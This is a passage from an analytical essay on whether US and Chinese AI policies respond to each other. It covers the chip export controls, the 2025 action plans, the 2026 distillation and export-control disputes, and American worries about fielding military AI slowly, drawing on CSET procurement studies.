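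Provinces and cities adapted the plan in documents that mostly repeated its national themes while promoting local industries. Shanghai hoped to rival Beijing as a centre of AI research. Beijing announced a large AI park in an outlying district, but Triolo and Goodrich saw no major resources behind it and expected companies to prefer places where AI firms already clustered. They also recalled that earlier national campaigns for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 seemed to have faded.

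Triolo and Goodrich called China's government programmes the most ambitious and best funded of any country that had made AI a priority. They expected the state to matter most where companies had little reason to invest, such as basic theory, and they thought the biggest boost would come from cities buying AI systems. Competition between local governments could also have produced more activity than a tightly run national programme, though some of it would have been wasteful. They were writing only seven months after the plan's release, so they could describe how officials had organised it but not what it achieved.

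Washington correctly judged that China's leaders were serious about AI but mostly misunderstood how the plan worked. Chinese companies would have continued to build AI without the State Council's plan. As with China's response to AlphaGo, part of Washington's apparent reaction to Beijing's strategy was a reaction to companies.

### The chip controls of October 2022

Triolo and Goodrich had found that China's greatest weakness was in chips. In early 2018, the AI applications of large Chinese technology companies ran on foreign processors. Companies commonly train AI models on graphics processors, and the only Chinese maker of these chips with money from the national chip fund was developing products at least ten years behind the best. From October 2022, Washington exploited this weakness through export controls.

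At first the United States restricted sales to particular Chinese firms. The controls of October 2022 went much further, limiting what China as a whole could obtain (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). The new rules covered advanced chips, the equipment to make them and related technical support. Without the limits on equipment, China could have replaced the banned chips with its own more quickly. Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024.

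The controls did not cover less powerful chips, so the American chip designer Nvidia developed the H800, a processor for the Chinese market that complied with the early rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on it. Nvidia also sold another chip, the H20, in China. When Washington began to require licences for that as well, the company wrote off billions of dollars of inventory.

The export controls were largely a change on the American side, so what China did next should show whether it reacts to US policy. But China had been trying for years to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, so anything it was already doing before October 2022 cannot count as a response to the controls.

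| Area | Before October 2022 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | A national priority in the five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 | Still a priority, with less access to foreign chips |
| Chips | More than $40 billion for memory chips and chip factories by early 2018; official calls for Chinese AI processors in late 2017 | Greater substitution of domestic technology |
| Open models | The 2021–2025 plan encourages open-source communities | A rapid increase in open Chinese models; the "AI+" plan of 2025 calls for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" |
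| Research | Less emphasis on saving computing power | More work on compressing models and running them cheaply |

Even the earlier column reflects some American influence. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 came after Washington had begun restricting individual firms, including the telecommunications company Huawei. Before 2018, an American review body had also blocked a Chinese attempt to buy Lattice, an American chip company. The plan for 2016–2020 is the safer baseline, and it already made self-reliance a priority. China therefore had this goal before the 2022 controls, which gave it a much better reason to pursue self-reliance.

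Chinese companies moved towards open models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. A Chinese company that fears losing access to American systems has good reason to want models it can keep on its own machines. Alibaba released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot began to release their models more openly.

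Jin and colleagues tried to measure the shift on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A developer who wants to change someone else's project usually makes a copy, called a fork. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by an average of 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. It was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power.

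Comparing the two countries helps rule out causes that affected both, but not causes that affected them differently. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls, and OpenAI did not offer it in China, so Chinese developers would have needed open models more than Americans did even if Washington had never restricted chips. Jin and colleagues call the pattern consistent with an effect of American policy but do not claim to have proved one. The growth in efficiency research is somewhat easier to connect with the controls, since scarce chips are an obvious reason to study how to use fewer of them, but companies everywhere wanted cheaper AI by then.

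Beijing also retaliated directly, with export controls of its own rather than AI policy. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened the chip rules again, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

Chinese companies still depend on foreign chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expected this to become a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. The controls probably pushed Chinese developers towards open and efficient models, and made Beijing more determined to have its own chips. I'm uncertain how much of this would have happened anyway, and I put more weight on the change in urgency than on any particular document.

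### The disputes of autumn 2026

As of June 2026, the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). An American interagency panel had already approved adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to listed firms.

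On 8 September three American security agencies publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but wrote that these companies had used intermediaries to get around American firms' regional restrictions and had broken the firms' terms of use. The agencies thought this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying that Beijing ordered it.

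The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both Chinese models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. Their wider claim could still be correct, and it fits the history of the chip controls. Distillation saves computing power, so a shortage of chips makes it more attractive, although a company with plenty of chips might also use it to save money.

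Less than six weeks later, on 16 October, China proposed export controls of its own. The commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ministries wanted to ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The proposed bans cover models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents for defence or critical infrastructure, among other technologies.

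The restricted technologies include the largest models. According to Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model is restricted if it meets any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Technology already public through open release or academic papers is exempt, so the restriction would cover Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 but not the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

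I know of no source that shows the draft was a response to the advisory, although the order of events makes it look like one. The best evidence against the idea is that Beijing was already considering restrictions before the advisory came out. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The advisory might still have affected the draft's timing or wording, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

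The two documents also deal with opposite problems. American agencies complained about what Chinese companies took from American models, while the Chinese draft restricts what leaves China. The draft would do nothing to stop distillation or to punish the United States for objecting to it. It also covers solar panels and gene therapy, which seem out of place in a reply to the advisory.

In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), China's commerce ministry describes changes to its list of restricted technology exports as routine since 2001, denies aiming at any country and cites the danger of AI that writes malicious code. The ministry would probably deny retaliation even if that were its motive, so its statement is weak evidence that it had other reasons.

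Rong offers a more specific explanation, arguing that the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent, pushed Beijing towards formal export controls. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the deal was over. Rong's explanation fits the draft well, because the draft covers transfers of ownership and changes of corporate control involving foreigners. If Rong is right, the controls are partly a response to an American company, though not to an American strategy.

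If a US government measure influenced the draft, the Commerce Department's request to Anthropic is a likelier candidate than the advisory. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that in June the department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from its most powerful models, a restriction it later lifted. Chinese officials were discussing similar limits a month after the request. The timing suggests a connection, but Chan does not claim one. The analyst Lian Jye Su told Chan that the draft could be a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on technology, which is too general to identify a particular measure.

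There is also some evidence of imitation. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued an export rule that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also exempted open models. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. Other regulators have used the same round number, so the match does not prove copying. But it suggests that Chinese officials had studied how Americans wrote such rules, even if they had their own reasons for wanting them.

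When Beijing responded to Washington that autumn, it did so openly. On 20 October the commerce ministry condemned an American order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, as well as new sanctions over trade secrets, and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report, traces the sanctions to the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI secrets. They could easily be mistaken for a reply to the Chinese draft because they came three days after it.

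## Strategies and statements issued within days of each other

The best-known pair of American and Chinese AI strategies also came out three days apart. On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, and on 26 July China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai.

### The two plans of July 2025

The American plan is 28 pages long, and Trump signed three accompanying executive orders on exporting American AI, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in the federal government. The Chinese plan has thirteen points. Charles Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, estimated that it would fit on two or three pages.

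Trump's epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI an "international public good" and addresses governments, companies and citizens everywhere. The table compares the English text of the Chinese plan with the American text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

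| Subject | United States, 23 July | China, 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | American dominance in AI | Wider access to AI and common international rules |
| Main audience | Federal agencies and American companies | Foreign governments, especially in poorer countries |
| Regulation | Repeal rules that slow AI; keep federal AI money from states with burdensome ones | Risk assessment, graded management of risks, shared standards |
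| Exports | Complete packages for countries that join "America's AI alliance"; tighter chip controls against adversaries | Joint laboratories, shared infrastructure, fewer "technology barriers" |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence in them | The United Nations as the "main channel" |
| Energy | Faster permits and a larger power grid | Joint standards for energy and water efficiency |
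| Open models | Government support | Government support |
| Armed forces | Faster adoption of AI | Nothing |

The two strategies differ most on exports. Washington offered hardware, models, software, applications and standards as one package, and wanted buyers to adopt American export controls. Beijing set no such condition in its plan, but gave far less detail about what anyone would receive.

### What Beijing could have written in three days

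Each government had its own reason to publish that week. Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January, giving officials 180 days to develop an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The period ended on 22 July, and the plan came out a day later. In Shanghai, the organisers of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2025) had told journalists on 25 June that their forums would run from 26 to 28 July. By 10 July they expected more than 1,200 guests, according to China Daily's *2025 World AI Conference to be held in Shanghai* (2025).

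The conference takes place every summer. *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) describes another action plan, on international cooperation, that Chinese ministries released there in July 2026. Beijing evidently likes to have something to announce at the conference, so the date of the 2025 plan can be explained without reference to the United States.

The notice of 25 June gave the conference's theme as "Global Solidarity in the AI Era". The Chinese plan states in its opening paragraph that "in the AI era, only through global solidarity" can the world get the full benefit of the technology. The organisers had chosen the language of solidarity at least four weeks before the American plan came out, although it looks like an answer to American talk of dominance.

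The plan's last three points continue earlier Chinese diplomacy. Lawfare recounts that in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping countries build their AI capacity. China and Zambia also chair a group of friends for this work, which has eighty countries and UN entities as members, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In April 2025 Xi Jinping told his government to help the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, improve its technology.

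China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded to Trump's plan within a day. When the news agency AFP asked about it at a press conference on 24 July 2025, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the emphasis "should not be on confrontation and competition" but on sharing the benefits of AI. In the three days between the two plans, Chinese officials also had time to sharpen a few sentences in their own plan, or in the speech Premier Li Qiang gave to open the World AI Conference. In that time, ministries can hardly have negotiated the plan's thirteen points, which cover subjects from data protection to water use.

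Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. At the Chinese foreign ministry's press conference on 29 July 2025, Guo said China was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for its headquarters. A government would rarely decide to found an international body at three days' notice, although officials could have drafted a proposal this vague quickly.

The Chinese plan may still be a reply to American policy in general. Trump's public order in January set a late-July deadline for an American plan whose purpose was "global AI dominance", so Chinese drafters had six months to prepare a contrast. The main lines of the American plan were also unsurprising. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025), an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, observed that Trump, like Biden, wanted to maintain American technological leadership. The second point of the Chinese plan, which calls to "reduce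 and remove technology barriers", is probably aimed at the chip controls, but these had been in force since 2022.

Graham Brookie wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* that the timing of the two announcements was "no coincidence", while Mok thought it might be one. Brookie gave no evidence. If he meant that Beijing wrote its plan in reply, the June notice is strong evidence against his claim. His claim is more plausible if he meant only that both governments were trying to win over the same countries that summer.

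On 29 July Guo said that the plan "draws on other countries' positive experience". This is an unusually open acknowledgement of foreign influence, but he named no country. He was also describing a conference where China had hosted dozens of foreign delegations, so the remark would have been polite whether or not it was true.

### A counter-offer, or the same policy twice

Mok called the Chinese plan a "charm offensive" meant for foreign readers and said China's tougher plans for winning the competition were in other documents. The foreign ministry's English text is timestamped 23:55 on the day of release, so he was wrong to write that Beijing had published the plan only in Chinese. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, since a government that wants to persuade foreigners would have a translation ready.

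Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) similarly observes that the White House treated the rest of the world mainly as a market. Iria Puyosa, another of the Atlantic Council's contributors, expected poorer countries to hesitate before depending on a power that seemed unwilling to consider their development. On this reading, the Chinese plan was a counter-offer to countries that disliked American terms. That seems to describe Beijing's offer accurately, but China had been making much the same offer at the UN for a year, so the American plan probably made it more attractive but did not cause it.

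Kenton Thibaut, also of the Atlantic Council, saw influence in the opposite direction. Chinese companies such as Huawei had long sold foreign governments complete AI systems, often with financing and training attached. Thibaut thought Washington's export packages showed that it was finally recognising a central part of Chinese strategy.

The American text gives this idea some support. The White House warned that if the United States failed to meet foreign demand, other countries would "turn to our rivals". In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI’s Great Power Paradox*, Emmie Hine counts only three substantive references to China in the plan, although the White House took a race with China for granted. It said that China had rapidly built out its power grid while American capacity stagnated, called for government tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points,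 and complained of Chinese companies' influence on international standards for surveillance.

The American plan does not mention DeepSeek, but ChinaTalk sees anxiety about the company's success in its demand for "leading open models founded on American values". The American plan therefore shows clearer signs of reaction than the Chinese one, even though it came out first. But the White House was reacting to Chinese companies and power stations, not to a Chinese strategy. It would also have had commercial reasons to promote American exports even if Huawei had not been a competitor.

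Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that the two governments' goals have converged, with both now wanting faster adoption of AI at home, more exports and open models, and safety measures that do not slow development. It gives mostly domestic reasons for this. Beijing had spent several years disciplining its technology companies, investment had dried up, and the economy needed growth. In Washington, a new president had replaced one whose officials cared more about the most advanced models and gave safety and economic opportunity roughly equal status. The two governments moved in opposite directions on safety, with the Americans lowering its priority while the Chinese slowly began to discuss the risks of advanced systems.

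In most of this, the two countries moved in parallel rather than reacting to each other. Safety may be an exception, because the article suggests that neither government wants strict rules that competitors might ignore. If so, each is holding back partly because of the other. But the article bases this on the low priority of safety in the two plans and quotes no official who gave it as a reason.

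A companion article, Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, finds a widening rift in the same two documents. It notes that the Chinese drafters named no other country and wanted common standards where the Americans wanted deregulation. The disagreement depends partly on how closely one reads the documents. Both governments want more data centres, for example, but the White House proposed to exempt many of them from environmental review, while Beijing proposed international standards for the power and water they use. Their shared wish for more data centres is weak evidence that either government influenced the other, because few governments in 2025 wanted to reduce the number.

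### October 2023, with the order reversed

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Biden signed his executive order on AI 12 days later, on 30 October. Judged by timing alone, Biden's order would look like a reply to Xi, so a gap of a few days is not good evidence that one government was replying to the other.

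Biden's order is very unlikely to have been a reply to China. The White House had said in July 2023 that it was developing an order, and most of what Biden signed instructed American agencies, for instance on testing AI systems for safety. He also had reason to sign before the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain was about to hold at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Both the United States and China signed the summit's declaration. In July 2025 the United States moved first and China second, and the case for a reply looks just as weak.

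Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October, the day before Xi announced the initiative, but this timing is weak evidence that the new controls prompted it. Chinese officials could not have drafted and cleared an international initiative overnight. The initiative does object to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, but that objection applies equally well to the original controls of October 2022. Washington makes so many announcements about AI and chips that almost any Chinese document will follow one within days.

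The initiative matters more as the source of the July 2025 plan, which builds on it according to both Hine and a notice from the American standards institute ANSI, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Guo said on 24 July that the Shanghai conference was also a step towards implementing the initiative. China's diplomatic programme on AI therefore began under a different American president and was almost two years old when Trump's plan appeared.

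### "AI Plus"

The State Council published its "AI Plus" plan about five weeks after the American plan. It is a better test of American influence on Chinese domestic policy than China's July plan, because it instructs ministries and provinces, whereas the July plan was mainly an appeal to foreigners. Officials would also have had time to revise a draft after the American plan came out.

The American plan did not lead China to create "AI Plus", which Li Qiang had announced in his work report of March 2024, eight months before Trump won the election. The name follows the "Internet+" campaign of 2015. Chinese drafters also mentioned "AI Plus" in the July plan. Any American influence must therefore be on the timing or content of the August document.

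ChinaTalk compared the two plans and found little sign that China's was a response to America's. The phrase "national security" appears 24 times in the American plan and once in the Chinese one, in a passage about domestic governance. The White House measured the United States against its rivals, while the State Council measured China against its own goal of basically achieving "socialist modernity" by 2035. The State Council also encouraged companies to mix automated and human services in fields such as law, finance and transport, and gave a separate item to farming, which the White House left out. The White House had much more on cybersecurity and on training electricians to build data centres.

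The overlap is mostly in attitude. The White House wanted a "try-first" culture in American industry, and the State Council wanted government to tolerate trial and error. Chinese leaders had been promising for years to tolerate honest mistakes in reform, so the close resemblance need not mean that one government borrowed from the other. Both governments also treated open models as a strategic asset. ChinaTalk traces both positions to the success of DeepSeek's open model in January 2025. As with AlphaGo in 2016, one company's product, this time a Chinese company's, may have influenced both governments at once.

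Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one of the plan's drafters, said in an interview that September that those involved had agreed throughout that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". Officials in the Trump administration might have agreed. Zhou's remark shows that the drafters wanted speed, but not whether they were worried about the United States or about slow growth. ChinaTalk suggests that most of the ministries that contributed did not deal with geopolitics. That is a plausible reason why the plan does not mention the United States, so the omission is weak evidence of what the leadership was thinking.

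### Official replies

Chinese spokespeople do reply explicitly to American documents, but usually when a reporter asks. The US *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) is a memorandum dated 9 January, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". At the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press conference on 13 January, just after the Pentagon announced the strategy, reporters asked about tariffs, Iran and a possible Japanese election, and nobody raised military AI.

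The American strategy again did not come up at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference on 14 January 2026. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, mentioned the Global AI Governance Initiative, but in answer to a question about China's place in an innovation ranking. The strategy's absence from two briefings does not mean that Beijing ignored it, because the PLA would not discuss its response at a Foreign Ministry briefing and another ministry could have commented.

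Later that month the defence ministry did respond to a Pentagon document, the wider National Defense Strategy. Xinhua's *US urged to take objective, rational perception of China* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, told the United States to stop hyping the "China military threat". He was again responding to a media query, six days after the strategy's release.

The replies about AI itself concerned particular American actions. In March, a Chinese television station asked about reports that the Pentagon was talking to companies about AI tools that would search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. The reporter quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who described the project as "a response to what's coming out of China". In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), published by China's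 Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Mao called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace, so each side presented itself as reacting to the other.

On 11 March Jiang answered a question about the Pentagon's demand that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI and about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He warned that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could make the disaster in *The Terminator* real. Neither he nor the questioner mentioned the January strategy.

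In the Chinese half of the defence ministry's bilingual text, Jiang says that people should remain in charge of military AI. Only the English half adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put that commitment in its first sentence. Because the commitment appears only in English, it is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of any instruction to the PLA.

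Chinese officials use stronger language about measures that cost Chinese companies money than about strategies. When the Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips and model parameters in January 2025, Guo promised "resolute actions" to protect Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025). In April 2026 he called American accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry answered threats of sanctions over distillation in a similar tone in its *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. Guo's two sentences on the AI Action Plan were mild. Strategies alone seem to worry Beijing less than restrictions do, or at least to give it less to complain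 about in public.

Answers like these are the only Chinese responses that American AI documents can be shown to have prompted. AFP asked about Trump's plan by name in July 2025, and without the plan Guo would have had no such question to answer. The effect is small, because an answer commits China to almost nothing and much of it repeats existing policy. Jiang, for example, ended his remarks on *The Terminator* by offering to work through the UN, an offer Chinese diplomats had been making for years.

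Diplomatic initiatives take more effort, and their timing tends to follow the calendar of the body that receives them. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen presented proposals on military AI at a UN meeting in June 2026 and called the military use of AI an irreversible trend. A month later, Xi gave the keynote speech in Shanghai on a "just and equitable" system for governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press conference of 17 July 2026. American policy very likely influences what Chinese diplomats emphasise at such events, because complaints about American dominance appeal to many of the governments present. But no one has shown that a particular American strategy caused China to launch an initiative or to bring one forward.

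A change in domestic policy would be the most important kind of response, because it moves money and changes what officials and companies do. None of these closely timed pairs includes a demonstrated example of such a change. "AI Plus" is the nearest candidate, but it was already Chinese policy more than a year before the American plan. There is much better evidence that the American chip controls affected Chinese domestic policy.

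## The American fear of putting AI into military use too slowly

Since about 2018, China has influenced American military policy mainly through the fear that the PLA would put AI into service before American forces did.

### Three fears

Officials often express this fear together with two others: that China will overtake the United States in inventing AI, and that an enemy with AI will make battlefield decisions faster than American commanders can. People confuse the three because all concern speed, but they call for different remedies. More money for university laboratories might protect a lead in research without helping a squadron that waits four years for new software. Faster purchasing would deliver the software, but the enemy might still decide faster if every American strike needed approval from several headquarters.

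The Pentagon has added to the confusion by using the phrase "speed of relevance" in two senses. In January 2018 its officials used it for getting equipment and policies to the troops in time to be useful. In July, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Integration Seeks to Buy Leaders Decision Time, Increase 'Speed of Relevance'* (2018) applied it to General Joe Dunford's effort to speed up decisions by senior leaders.

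A military can also adopt AI quickly but make decisions slowly. Sam Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's habit of centralising decisions may limit what it gains from AI tools for commanders. A Chinese brigade might receive such a tool years before an American one and still respond more slowly.

### How deployment speed became the main worry

In November 2017 Kania was still writing about which country would lead in AI as a whole. She wrote that American forces had an early advantage in information-age technologies, but that primacy in AI could remain contested.

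The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), issued two months later under James Mattis, said that success "no longer goes to the country that develops a new technology first", but to the one that integrates it better and changes how it fights. The Pentagon expected many new technologies to come from companies, which meant that rival states and even terrorist groups could get them too. If everyone can buy roughly the same AI, an army gains much more from using it well than from its own country having invented it.

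Officials also said their own department was "over-optimized for exceptional performance" and so delivered things late. They blamed long approval chains and "overly risk-averse thinking", and promised faster delivery and frequent upgrades. They warned that the United States would rapidly lose its military advantage without modernisation.

The summary is weaker evidence of a fear specifically about Chinese AI. Its passage on speed covers all technology, and AI appears under only one of its eight areas for modernisation. Officials named competition with China and Russia as the department's main priority, but they did not claim either country was adopting technology faster.

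Mattis put more emphasis on speed when he presented the strategy than the written version does. U.S. Central Command quotes him as saying that success goes to the country that "more swiftly adapts its way of fighting", but "more swiftly" is not in the written version. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary January Message to the Team*, his deputy told staff that "we cannot afford to wait".

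The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, tied this worry to AI and to China. It approved its final report in March 2021, after two years of work. According to Army Times, the 756-page report called for billions of dollars of investment and warned that the United States would probably lose its leadership in AI to China within a decade if it did not act. That warning was about invention and industry as much as the armed forces. But the commission also found the government unprepared to adopt AI rapidly for national security, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) reported, and its main goal concerned adoption. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reports that it wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases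 final report* quotes the commissioners as writing that the United States "must act now to field AI systems".

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted speed, but not regardless of the risks. Its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has one chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare and another on establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems. Its *Final Report* (2021) also rejects the most popular comparison, saying that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon".

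### The argument for speed

American warnings from these years seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, they amount to this:

1. In war, the advantage goes to whichever military fields AI first.
2. China fields AI faster, because its government can direct companies and accepts more risk.
3. American purchasing rules, testing and objections from technology companies cause delay.
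4. Delay is therefore a greater danger to the United States than haste.

The conclusion does not follow from the other three statements alone. Even if China is faster and being first helps, a faulty system could do more harm than a late one. Anyone who accepts the conclusion is also judging how often and how badly AI fails.

### The value of being first

The Pentagon's 2018 summary supports a weaker claim than the argument for moving quickly, because a country can achieve "better" integration than its rivals without starting earlier. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916. In 1940 the German army, which had started later, used them far more effectively by combining them with radio and aircraft.

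Still, starting early can help. Officers need time to learn what a new system does well and where it fails, and some AI improves with data that only regular use produces. Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA scholar who feared that a war might leave no time to catch up, made much the same point.

The Pentagon's point about commercial technology is also a reason not to rush. Rivals can catch up if they can buy the same AI, and a military that waits a year may get a better model. Being first probably matters most for systems that need long practice and military data, such as a network that connects sensors to weapons. It matters much less for a language model that summarises reports, which a competitor could install within weeks.

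### Chaillan's warning and Chinese complaints

The best-known American warning came from Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force. He resigned in September 2021 in protest at the military's slow pace of technological change, and in October he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". He said cyber defences in some government departments were at "kindergarten level", according to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). He also blamed Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon and long debates about AI ethics.

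Chaillan then objected to the headlines. In a LinkedIn post reproduced in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021), he wrote that he had never said the United States had lost, and had meant that it would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up. This is milder than "already a done deal", but he added that China was already leading in AI and cyber, not in ten years "as some reports mention". That claim went further than the commission had gone in March, and further than the Western intelligence assessments in Insurance Journal's *Pentagon Ex-Software Chief Claims China Has Already Won AI Battle* (2021), which expected Chinese dominance in AI within about a decade.

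The Pentagon's reaction was mixed. Breaking Defense reported that the Army's chief information officer rejected the idea that America had no chance, while The Washington Times (2021) reported that the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, had invited Chaillan in to discuss his concerns. Verdict noted that Chaillan was listed as the founder of a cybersecurity start-up that sold to federal agencies, so he could benefit commercially from alarm about cyber defence. His three years in the job had probably taught him much more about American delays than about what PLA units were using.

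Chinese military authors complain about the PLA in similar terms. Zeng's study of 140 Chinese articles, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, quotes one from 2021 that calls China's development of military AI "relatively lagging behind" and its use in training "relatively weak". Others placed China behind the United States, Israel and Russia in the practical use of military AI.

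Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for his 2024 CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Most of the 59 treated the United States as ahead in military use of AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military intelligentization was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought might be an overstatement.

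Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China had little combat data for training AI because it had not fought a war for more than four decades. They added that exercises were a poor substitute, and also described weak sensors, data links that could not carry enough video, and a lack of common testing standards.

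These articles may make the PLA look slower than it is. Bresnick selected the 59 because they discussed obstacles, so naturally they describe many. Some authors had no PLA affiliation and may not have known about secret programmes, and those who did know could not have written about them. But Chinese authors take a professional risk when they criticise the PLA, which makes their criticism more credible.

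Insiders in both countries could gain from saying that the rival was ahead, so their testimony is most useful about their own organisations. Chaillan knew how the Pentagon bought software, and the Dalian officers knew that their records were on paper. Their accounts suggest that both militaries were slow, but don't show which was slower.

### What the PLA has asked for and bought

Procurement records are better evidence of military adoption than opinions are, but they cover only its early stages. A military first publishes a request, or tender. It then awards a contract, the supplier delivers a product, and troops test it and perhaps put it into regular use. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) explain in *Harnessed Lightning* that requests signal demand, while contract awards signal supply. Neither a request nor a contract shows that a system works or that a unit uses it.

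CSET has published three large studies of these records. The first was *Harnessed Lightning*. The second, published in September 2025, examined the PLA's suppliers. The third, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, February 2026), examined what the PLA requested.

| Study | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues, October 2021 | 343 AI-related contracts out of 18,354 public equipment contracts, April–November 2020 | AI made up 1.9% of contracts; PLA spending on AI was probably above $1.6 billion a year |
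| CSET, September 2025 | 2,857 AI-related award notices, 2023–24 | 1,560 organisations won at least one contract; 338 won two or more |
| Probasco and colleagues, February 2026 | More than 9,000 AI-related requests, 2023–24 | Wide experimentation, mostly with small budgets and short deadlines |

The 2021 figures do not suggest that the PLA was racing ahead. Fedasiuk and colleagues used a broad definition of AI that included ready-made drones and automatic weather monitoring, and still found that AI was a small part of what the PLA bought. The share was higher, at 5%, among contracts that the service branches awarded directly. The navy's largest public AI contract, for fitting new equipment pods to drones, was worth only $1.3 million. The PLA's estimated spending on AI was roughly equal to the American military's, but the estimate is a minimum because it excludes classified contracts.

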